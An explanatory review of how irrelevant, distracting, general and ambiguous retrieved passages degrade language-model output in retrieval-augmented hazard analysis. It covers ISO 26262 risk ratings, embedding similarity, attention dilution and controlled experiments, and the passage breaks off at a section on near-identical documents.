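# Irrelevant and general context in retrieval-augmented safety analysis: how it degrades language model output and how it can be filtered

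## How retrieved text enters a safety analysis

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, information that was not in its training data. A search program finds passages in a document collection and adds them to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. Researchers have tried RAG on safety work such as listing the hazards of a laboratory procedure, deriving requirements for a self-driving car and answering patients' questions. RAG is appealing in these fields because their documents are long and specialised. But the search also returns unhelpful text, which can make the answer worse than if the model had received no documents.

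Research on language models also uses the word "safety" to describe whether a model refuses harmful requests. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for instance, measures how retrieval changes the rate of harmful answers, and that rate was highest when one of the retrieved documents contained the harmful answer. Refusing harmful requests is separate from producing a good safety analysis, because a model could refuse every such request and still miss a burn hazard in a student laboratory.

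### What a safety analysis produces

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) defines hazard analysis as identifying, assessing and controlling hazards. A hazard is a system condition that could contribute to an accident under worst-case assumptions. The written analysis usually includes the hazards with their causes and consequences, a risk rating for each, and requirements that keep the risk acceptable.

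The automotive version is called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and the international standard ISO 26262 prescribes it for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. As *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) describes it, engineers first define the system and its operating situations, work out how it could malfunction in them, and rate each hazardous event. They then set a safety goal for each event and derive requirements from the goals, first for the whole system and then for individual components.

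Each hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how well the driver or other people could still avoid the harm; at C3, they mostly could not. A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Events that fall below A are rated QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

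Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) reproduce the table in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, and its 36 cells can be derived by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The sum works only for classes of 1 and above. An event with severity S0 stays at QM whatever its other ratings, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps this principle in its proposed extension of the standard. One of the hazards that Becker and colleagues rate is a lane-centring system that steers too little, so that the car leaves the road at high speed and hits a rigid obstacle. With a distracted driver on a divided highway, the ratings are S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and therefore give ASIL D.

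The level is determined by the ratings, so one wrong rating can make it wrong. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on industrial HARA cases. In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction while a vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. Engineers had rated it S3, E4, C1, which gives ASIL B. A model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3, which raised the level to D. That mistake is overcautious and would mostly cost money. The models also often set the level too low. They assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that engineers had placed at A, B or C, and to 41.0% when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first.

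Engineers have several methods for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guidewords such as "more than intended" or "intermittent" to each function of a system to look for dangerous deviations. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up, from the ways each function can fail to the effects on the whole system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works from the top down. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises how analysts model the system as control loops and look for commands that would be unsafe if a controller gave them, left them out, mistimed them or held them for the wrong length of time. These methods produce a lot of documentation. For lane centring alone, Becker and colleagues arrived at 5 vehicle-level hazards, 48 unsafe control actions,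 211 potential faults and 73 safety requirements. Engineers would understandably like a language model to do some of this work, and would want it to have the right documents.

### From document to prompt

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) divides a realistic RAG system into four stages (splitting, retrieval, reranking and generation) and gives examples of errors at each stage.

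A program first splits every document into passages, also called chunks. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives the usual size as 100 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Where the program cuts can affect whether a search finds the answer. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a search on why the Philippines is prone to typhoons missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country", and the name was in the passage before it.

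An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of typically 768 to 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. In Lopez Fune's example, a sentence about a cat sleeping on a sofa is close to one about a dog resting on a couch and far from one about a falling stock market.

When a user enters a query, the same model converts that into an embedding as well, and the retriever compares it with every stored passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and a passage embedding p,

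cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the result, which lies between −1 and 1. For example, with lists of three numbers, a query (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a passage (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, since both vectors have length 1. A passage at (0, 0.6, 0.8), also of length 1, has a similarity of 0.36 to the query.

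The retriever sorts the passages by this score and returns the best k, the "top-k". *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses k = 5 in its main experiments, and *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses 16. A plain top-k rule sets no minimum score, so the retriever returns k passages even if the collection contains nothing useful.

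Some systems add a reranker at this point, a second model that takes the query together with each passage and reorders the passages, or a relevance filter that removes some of them. The remaining passages go into the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking* uses a simple prompt for GPT-5, with an instruction to answer from the context, then the passages in document order with no labels marking which ones matter, and then the question.

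The document collection for a safety analysis tends to mix text about the specific system with more general text. Balu and colleagues combined the documentation of one self-driving system, Apollo, with standards such as ISO 26262, which apply to road vehicles in general. A query about a camera in the rain can match text from both.

### Four kinds of unhelpful passage, on an invented example

Suppose a student asks a RAG system: "What are the hazards of heating ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates?" The situation comes from a benchmark of laboratory safety tasks by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*. Their reference answer has three hazards: flammable vapour can ignite, hot containers or spilled solvent can cause burns, and breathing too much vapour damages health. The rest of the example is invented. Imagine that k is 5 and that the retriever returns these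 passages:

| Kind | Invented passage | Bearing on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | "Ethanol and toluene give off flammable vapour, which a hot plate can ignite if the container is open. Breathing toluene vapour causes headache and dizziness." | Supports two of the three hazards |
| Irrelevant | "Check the laboratory's pipettes every six months and record the result in the equipment log." | None |
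| Distracting | "A sealed flask of toluene can burst when heated, because the vapour has no way out." | Right solvent, wrong container |
| General | "Wear eye protection and gloves when handling chemicals, and know where the nearest fire extinguisher is." | True of almost any experiment |
| Ambiguous | "This model is unsuitable for flammable solvents unless the external controller is fitted." | Depends on which hot plate "this model" is |

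An irrelevant passage does not support any part of the correct answer. The pipette passage is one example, and it looks harmless because it has so little to do with heating solvents.

A distracting passage is also irrelevant in this sense, but it resembles the query and leads the model towards a wrong or incomplete answer. The sealed-flask passage is accurate, and it would be important for a sealed flask. An open container cannot build up pressure in that way, so a model that repeats the warning in its answer adds a false hazard. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ordinary question answering, in which the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born and the distracting sentence gives the birth date of his son Robert. The paper treats distraction as a matter of degree, which seems right, because the same passage can mislead one model and leave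 another's answer unchanged.

A general passage contains nothing specific to the case, but it is harder to object to than the others because it is true and on topic. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless suspect that accurate but general text lowered scores when they added retrieval to their laboratory tasks. Diemert and Weber found similar text in model output. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, 78 questions about the hazards of a water heater and sorted every word of the replies by its value to an analyst. They classed about 37% of the words as "correct but not useful".

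An ambiguous passage could apply to more than one case, product version or reading of the query. The sentence about the external controller may be decisive if it concerns the student's hot plate, but the passage doesn't show whether it does. Splitting documents carelessly produces many such passages, like the one about "the country" and its typhoons.

These kinds overlap. A general passage becomes distracting when it leads the model to discuss gloves and goggles at the expense of burns.

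### Measuring the retrieval and the answer

Kim and colleagues provide measures that separate what the retriever found from what the model wrote. They start from "must-have" statements, the facts a correct answer has to contain. The hot-plate example has three, one for each hazard. A passage counts as relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one of them.

**Retrieval precision** is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. Only the useful passage is relevant, so precision is 1/5, or 20%. The general and ambiguous passages, which a chemist might call on topic, count as irrelevant, just as the pipette text does.

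**Coverage** is the share of must-have statements that at least one retrieved passage supports. The useful passage supports the statements about ignition and vapour exposure, but no passage mentions burns, so coverage is 2/3, or 67%.

The other two measures score the model's answer. For example, the model might write four statements: vapour can ignite and cause a fire; the containers may burst from pressure; the student should wear eye protection and gloves; and a fire extinguisher should be close by.

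**Factuality** is the share of the answer's statements that are correct. The statement about bursting containers is wrong and the other three are right, so factuality is 3/4, or 75%.

**Completeness** is the share of must-have statements that the answer contains. This answer mentions ignition but not burns or vapour exposure, so its completeness is 1/3, or 33%.

Kim and colleagues also score each answer as a whole, and this one fails on both factuality and completeness. An answer passes on factuality only if every statement in it is correct, and on completeness only if it includes every must-have statement.

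Comparing coverage with completeness helps to locate the fault. Vapour exposure was in the retrieved text but not in the answer, so the retriever did not cause that omission. Burns were not in the retrieved text, but the answer could still have included them. Completeness can exceed coverage because a model can also supply facts from its training, and a closed-book answer (one written with no retrieved text) might well have mentioned burns.

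### Why omission is the dangerous error

A supervisor who reads in the student's answer that an open container may burst can recognise the statement as false and cross it out. But nothing on the page would make her think of burns. To notice that they are missing, she would have to redo the analysis herself, which is the work the tool should have saved her. Crossing out the false statement also makes the answer look better, because factuality rises from 75% to 100% while completeness stays at 33%.

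GPT-4o gave such an answer to the original scenario, listing flammable vapours, open containers and a failure of the temperature control, all of which relate to fire risk. It left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues warn that such incomplete assessments may mislead laboratory staff. In their survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 30% rated their trust in model suggestions at 3 or higher on a five-point scale. People who trust a list are presumably less likely to look for what it omits.

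A model can also identify a hazard but leave out important details. Wu and colleagues found that their nine models often named the right malfunction and the right collision but dropped details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one example, the engineers' text describes a car accelerating by itself on a downhill urban road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version has a straight urban road and a vehicle "ahead". The model can't fairly be faulted for omitting the slope, since the scenario, as Wu and colleagues print it, doesn't mention one. But the scenario does include the distance, which matters for the controllability rating because it affects whether the driver has time to brake.

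An error early in a HARA carries into later stages because each stage works from the output of the one before. A hazard that nobody lists gets no rating, no safety goal and no requirement, and probably no test. Leaving out a driving situation can lower a hazard's rating but cannot raise it, because ISO 26262 requires the most severe result to stand. Becker and colleagues rated each hazard across 48 driving situations and several levels of automation. For a partly automated car whose driver is paying attention, they rated insufficient steering ASIL B. They then added the case of a driver who is not paying attention, citing reports that people had misused such systems in this way, and the rating rose to ASIL D.

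## Explanations of why unhelpful passages are retrieved and why they change the answer

In the hot-plate example, only one of the five passages was useful. The other four do harm only if the retriever returns them and the model then writes a worse answer because they are in the prompt.

### Similar but not useful

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how training an embedding model pulls the embeddings of matched queries and passages together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Cosine similarity is therefore a good measure of whether two texts share a subject, but it does not measure whether a passage will improve the answer, which depends on what the user needs and what information the language model already has.

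The information scientist William Cooper had already distinguished topical relevance from usefulness, or "utility", in 1971, but search research concentrated on relevance. One reason, according to *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is that people can label whether a text is on topic fairly easily, while its usefulness varies with who is asking and why.

In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity scores could tell passages that support an answer from passages that don't. Cosine similarity and BM25 (a standard score based on shared words) did this almost perfectly when the unhelpful passages came from searches on unrelated topics, but no better than chance when they were about the same query and contained no answer. A similarity score could therefore exclude the passage about pipettes in the hot-plate example, but probably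 not the one about sealed flasks.

Even passages that people judge relevant may not help. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, had Llama-3-8B answer search queries with and without retrieved passages. They scored each answer by its similarity to passages that human assessors had marked as relevant. Better retrieval correlated only weakly with better answers, and the correlation shrank as they added passages. Some queries had highly relevant passages but poor answers. They found no cases in which irrelevant passages led to large gains, so relevance seems closer to necessary than sufficient.

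### Passages that match almost any query

An invented example shows why general text does well in a similarity search. Suppose each number in an embedding stood for one subject, which is much tidier than in reality. The embedding of a query that mentions four subjects equally has 0.5 in four places and 0 elsewhere. A passage about just one of those subjects has a similarity of 0.5 to the query. The embedding of a general passage that touches equally on sixteen subjects, including those four, has 0.25 in sixteen places, which also gives a similarity of 0.5. If the next query mentions four other subjects from the sixteen, the specific passage's similarity drops to 0, but the general passage's stays at 0.5.

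The example also shows a problem with long queries. The specific passage scores 0.5 whichever of the four subjects it covers, so a query about ethanol, toluene, open containers and hot plates could return a passage on cleaning hot plates, even though the danger comes from the combination of all four. Engineers have seen similar keyword matching in searches of automotive standards.

Hubness is the tendency of a few points to appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) links it to the large number of dimensions in an embedding, which makes distances more alike and turns a few passages into hubs, so that searches rarely or never return most of the rest.

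*HypRAG* (2026) measured the effect on 100,000 web passages by retrieving the top 10 for each of 6,980 queries. With one method of condensing a passage into a single embedding, the searches never returned 97.45% of the passages. At least 30% would have been left out with any method, because the result lists had only 69,800 places in total, but here about 2,550 passages filled all of those places, each appearing in 27 lists on average. The proposed explanation is that passages near the centre of the collection are fairly close to everything. The severity depends heavily on the embedding method, and the paper's own method produced a quarter of the imbalance of another common method.

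Lopez Fune reports that cosine similarities between random vectors with m numbers each are typically around 1/√m, which is about 0.04 for 768 numbers and 0.02 for 3,072. The gap between the best and second-best match also shrinks as m grows, so a slight change in the query or in where a program splits a document can change the ranking. These experiments used synthetic data, and real embeddings are far from random. It seems likely that general safety guidance often becomes a hub (a passage retrieved for many different queries), but experiments on web passages and random points can't establish that.

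### Attention shared among more passages

Once the passages are in the prompt, the model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh them. It gives each piece of text a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose each passage had a single score, with 2 for the useful passage and 1 for every other. With one other passage present, the useful one gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73% of the weight. With fifteen others, its share falls to 7.39 / (7.39 + 40.77), or 15%. It still has more weight than any other single passage, but the other fifteen together have 85%.

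The scores of the other passages matter as much as their number. If the fifteen scored −2 instead of 1, the useful passage would keep 78%, more than it had beside a single close match.

This picture is simplified. A real model computes attention between individual tokens, many times across many layers, and never assigns one score to a whole passage. But the picture still predicts that similar text should do more harm than unrelated text of the same length.

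Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how surrounding text affects a model's recall of a fact, using five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The prompt contained one fact, such as that the secret code of the river is 4821, and the model had to complete a sentence with the code. Neutral text around the fact barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or better with up to 32,000 tokens of it. When the surrounding sentences had the same format as the fact, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more.

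Most of that damage came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate without such a conflict and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one. In a safety analysis, ambiguous passages could create the same kind of conflict, for example if two versions of a manual give different temperature limits for "this model".

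Liu also measured the share of attention on the correct fact. This share fell from 51–77% in a short prompt to 17–31% among competing sentences, and it predicted errors much better than length did. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports a similar decline when the supporting text stayed the same and the competing background grew.

A lower attention weight is weak evidence that attention caused the error, because Liu did not intervene on the weights and calls the evidence predictive, not causal. Attention can also be a poor guide to which passages help. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) ranked passages by how much attention Llama-3.1-8B gave them. This ranking scored 38 out of 100, compared with 52 for the retriever's original order.

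Liu, Wang and colleagues tested more directly how much a model's response depends on each passage. They kept the response fixed, removed one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the response became. The dependence on each passage fell as the number of passages grew, with an elasticity of −0.68, so doubling the number of passages reduced it by about 38%. Dividing a fixed total equally among the passages would have reduced it by 50%.

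Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested competition with ordinary passages instead of secret codes. They gave two small models one passage with the answer and 19 close matches without it. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 52.5% with the answer passage alone to 24.5% for Phi-2, and from 51.5% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then replaced 15 of the 19 close matches with passages from much further down the search ranking, keeping the total length nearly the same. This raised the share by 6 percentage points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen, although the Qwen result could be due to chance. Competition therefore explains part of the loss. The rest could come from the four close matches that remained, or from reading 20 passages instead of one.

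Newer and larger models may be much less affected by irrelevant passages. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared answers based on only the necessary pages of a document with answers based on the top three retrieved pages. When the three included every necessary page, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost far more, 35 to 39 points, when a necessary page was missing.

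### Position in the prompt

A passage's effect can also depend on where it appears in the prompt. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) describes the best-known pattern, "lost in the middle", in which models make better use of text near the beginning or end of a prompt. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer requires several facts, and found that answers were best when the relevant passages were at the end and worst when they were in the middle.

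Tian and colleagues got a different result for the end position. With fifteen reranked passages and 6,980 queries, retrieval improved the answer score by 9.2% when the highest-ranked passage came first and by 6.1% when it came last. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* tested four models with three types of distracting document and found weak positions outside the middle as well. The position bias depended on the type of distracting document and the total number of documents.

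Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, tested whether these effects could be reproduced with current models. They found that a small set of test questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. With a real retriever, the effects of order and of the number of documents depended strongly on the model and on retrieval quality, and conclusions from experiments that started with the correct documents did not always hold. General advice about ordering is therefore hard to justify, and a team building a safety tool would need to test the order with its own model and documents.

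Hazard lists are also longer than the answers in most of these tests. *Reproducing and Analyzing the "Lost in the Middle"* (Samanta, 2026) found that the middle effect persists to some degree in long answers.

### Length alone

A long prompt might make answers worse even if nothing in it is misleading. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took problems that models could usually solve and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the problem and the question. "Retrieval" in their title means finding the text within the prompt, not searching a document collection. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

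The essays used as filler in that test could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still generally fell, though by less, and the effect varied between models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. They then masked the filler in two open models, Llama and Mistral, so that the models could not attend to it. Only the distance between problem and question remained, yet accuracy fell by between 7.9 and 50 points across the tasks.

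Yinuo Liu disputes the masking test. In the secret-code task, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers. Models don't encounter such gaps in training, and the gap itself may cause the errors.

This is a good objection when the task is to look up a fact, but it is less decisive for reasoning. On multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Liu accepts that length may still matter for reasoning, and hazard analysis requires a lot of reasoning.

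A typical RAG prompt is fairly short. Sixteen passages of 500 tokens come to 8,000 tokens. The small open models that Du and colleagues tested with essays had already lost much of their accuracy by about that length. However, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task in the blank-space test, even at 30,000 tokens.

### Retrieved text in place of the model's own knowledge

Attention and position explain how a model can overlook a useful passage, but not why its answer gets worse when none of the retrieved passages is useful.

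Tian and colleagues tested this case by giving the model only passages that assessors had judged irrelevant. The answers were usually slightly worse than closed-book answers. The largest average drop, 3.6%, occurred with just two passages. Passages in that collection average 56 words, so length probably didn't cause the drop. More plausibly, the model wrote about the passages instead of using what it had learned in training. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it mentioned the model's own knowledge but then asked for an answer "based on the given context".

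Zhang, Bi and colleagues selected questions that a model could answer without retrieval, then added passages that people had marked as correct evidence. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to retrieval, because accuracy on questions selected this way starts at about 100% and can hardly rise. Still, it shows that a correct passage can do harm when the model could already answer the question.

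In a hazard list, this kind of displacement would appear as an omission. A model that would have mentioned burns without the retrieved passages might write only about ignition and vapour because the passages cover those. Such omissions make this perhaps the most worrying explanation for safety work. However, the evidence comes from general question answering and measures only the result, not the process inside the model.

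### When a passage is worth keeping

These explanations all lead to the same practical question: does adding this passage make the answer better or worse? The value of a passage d can be defined as

V(d) = expected answer score with d − expected answer score without d

Zhang, Bi and colleagues used a version of this definition, counting a passage as useful if a model was more accurate with it than with no passage. On questions that people had typed into Google, Qwen3-32B answered 34.5% correctly without retrieval, 64.1% with all of the top 20 passages, and 78.4% with only the useful ones from those 20. The last figure is a ceiling, because the test for usefulness requires the correct answer, which a deployed filter would not have.

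They also found that usefulness depends on the model. On two of their three datasets, only about half of the passages that people marked as correct evidence were useful to a given model, and each model did best with the passages useful to it. A passage may not help a model that can already supply the fact without it, or one that can't interpret the text.

A working system has to decide before it knows the answer. Let p be the probability that a passage is useful, g the gain in the answer score if it is, and h the harm if it is not. The expected value of keeping it is

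p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is positive when p × (g + h) is greater than h, so the rule is to keep the passage if

p > h / (g + h)

For example, if a useful passage adds 0.10 to the score and a useless one subtracts 0.02, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 0.17. The system should keep any passage with more than a one-in-six chance of helping, even if it is probably useless. If the gain and the harm are equal, the threshold rises to 0.50.

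Real values of g and h are hard to find, but the results from Tian and colleagues allow a rough estimate. On one set of queries, two relevant passages improved the answer score by 10.3% and two irrelevant ones reduced it by 3.6%. Treating each pair as a single item gives a threshold of 0.26. The harm also depends on the model. In *VELD-QA*, extra pages degraded the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than those of GPT-6 Astra, so the same passage might be worth dropping for one model and keeping for the other.

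Estimating the probability p from cosine similarities requires checking how often passages with a given score were useful. A similarity of 0.8 does not mean that a passage has an 80% chance of being useful.

In safety work, a missed hazard usually does more harm than a false warning. Suppose it counts five times as much, and a useful passage helps only by revealing hazards the model would otherwise miss. Then g rises from 0.10 to 0.50. If a useless passage only adds false warnings, h stays at 0.02 and the threshold falls to 0.02 / 0.52, or about 0.04, so even a passage with a 5% chance of revealing such a hazard would be worth including.

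But useless passages can also cause omissions, by displacing what the model would otherwise have written. If all of their harm is of this kind, h must also be multiplied by five, and the threshold returns to 0.17. The seriousness of missed hazards therefore justifies keeping doubtful passages only to the extent that those passages add errors a reviewer can cross out.

The rule also works only if each passage has a value of its own, but some passages are useful only together. In the hot-plate example, suppose a second passage shows that "this model" in the ambiguous warning about the external controller is the student's hot plate. Each passage alone might lower the score by 0.02, while the two together raise it by 0.10. A filter that judges them separately would drop both, including the warning. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out such combinations.

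Conversely, two passages with the same warning may each look valuable, although the second adds nothing once the first is included. Shim and colleagues show cases in which several passages each led to the correct answer alone but to a wrong one together. A complete solution would compare every possible selection, and sixteen passages allow 65,536. Zhang, Tang and colleagues point out that most methods avoid this by judging each passage independently.

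## Controlled experiments that add irrelevant passages

If the explanations above are right, text that resembles the query should do more harm than unrelated text, and added passages should do the most harm when the model could already answer correctly without them. Researchers can test these predictions by asking a model the same question several times and changing only the text around it. Almost all of these experiments use short questions with one known answer, and some of the results seem to contradict each other.

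### Arithmetic problems and random documents

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. In one attempt, the model used the 10 months for Maria's soap and answered $960.

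When it wrote out its reasoning, OpenAI's Codex solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every version of only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was off-topic (80.7%). Telling the model in the prompt that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%. Codex is long obsolete, but several later experiments have found the same difference between on-topic and off-topic text.

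In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues tested retrieved documents instead of single sentences. They gave a model the document containing the answer, then added documents that the retriever had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Adding one such document cut accuracy by as much as 25%, and accuracy kept falling as they added more. Using a stronger retriever, trained to tell close matches apart, did not solve the problem. But adding random documents sometimes raised accuracy, by up to about 35%.

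That last result suggested that adding random text might help a RAG system. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated the test with other models and settings. The benefit disappeared for several modern models trained to follow instructions and was much weaker for Llama 3. The paper attributes the original gains largely to the settings used to run the models. A team building a safety tool today therefore has little reason to add random text.

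### A score for distraction

Amiraz and colleagues wanted to measure how distracting a particular passage is. They give a model a question q and one irrelevant passage p. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does something other than decline:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

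If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, for example, the distracting effect is 0.7. The score takes little computation because the model only processes the prompt and does not write an answer. However, a model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also produces a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score to rank passages for the same question, because answering from memory should affect all the passages' scores about equally.

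To check whether the score predicts real errors, they placed a distracting passage next to one that contained the answer. They called a passage weakly distracting if its score was below 0.2 and strongly distracting if it was above 0.8. They tested seven open models from 2024 on questions that people had typed into Google. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the answer passage alone, then how many points that percentage fell when each kind of distracting passage was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages. The smallest models come first.

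| Model | Correct with answer passage alone (%) | Points lost to a weakly distracting passage | Points lost to a strongly distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

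A single strongly distracting passage lowered scores by about 6 to 11.5 points, even though the answer was right beside it. Greater model size gave only partial protection. The models with 3 billion parameters lost the most, but the largest, with 70 billion, still lost 5.9 points.

Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distracting passages. Passages that were merely about a related topic, like the one on Lincoln's son, were the least distracting. On average, the most distracting type stated a wrong answer with a hedge, such as "may have been". In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the distracting passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B named that film, although another passage in the prompt pointed to the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

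This passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. But different models' scores correlated strongly across all passages, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. Safety documents contain many hedges and negations because they describe what may happen and what a device is not suitable for. Such sentences could plausibly mislead models in the same way, but the experiment used only general-knowledge questions.

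Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting, probably because an irrelevant passage must closely resemble an answer for both the retriever and the reranker to rank it highly, so it also looks like an answer to the language model. A reranker can still be worth using because it also moves relevant passages up. But keeping only the top five of twenty passages may remove the harmless irrelevant ones and keep the harmful ones.

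### Related and unrelated documents of the same length

That experiment used short passages, whereas *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with whole documents of 10 to 40 pages. It asked the models 270 questions, each answerable from one source document, and gave them that document alone, with two or four related documents, or with two or four unrelated ones.

The related documents covered the same subject as the source but did not contain the answer. Luo and colleagues checked this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then by hand. The unrelated documents for each question were the related documents of other questions. Both groups therefore came from the same pool and had similar lengths, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from the subject matter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

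| Documents added to the source | gpt-5-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| 2 unrelated | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| 2 related | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| 4 unrelated | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 related | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

gpt-5-mini lost 5.6 points with four related documents and only 1.5 with four unrelated ones. The gap between related and unrelated documents was statistically significant for this model when Luo and colleagues combined both document counts (p = 0.016). The gap is less clear for the other two models. Grok 4.3 lost 6.2 points with four related documents and 3.7 with four unrelated ones. All five results for Gemini 3.5 Flash are within 2.2 points of each other, or about six questions.

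Luo and colleagues ran each test only once, and they call the effect directional rather than precise. The related documents were also slightly longer. The median prompt was about 383,000 characters with four related documents and 362,000 with four unrelated ones, and this difference in length could account for a small part of the gap.

None of the models lost much, even though four related documents more than tripled the length of the typical prompt. The worst drop was about 6 points. *VELD-QA* found similarly small losses, with extra pages lowering the scores of Claude models and GPT-6 Astra by only a few points. By contrast, the small models that Repantis and colleagues tested lost more than half of their correct answers among 19 short passages. For recent models, then, a distracting document seems to be a modest problem as long as the right document is also in the prompt.

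### Nearly identical documents

Distraction is harder to avoid when the wrong document is almost a copy of the right one. Engineering archives contain many near-copies, such as successive editions of a manual or specifications for two variants of the same brake, and passages from them are often ambiguous.

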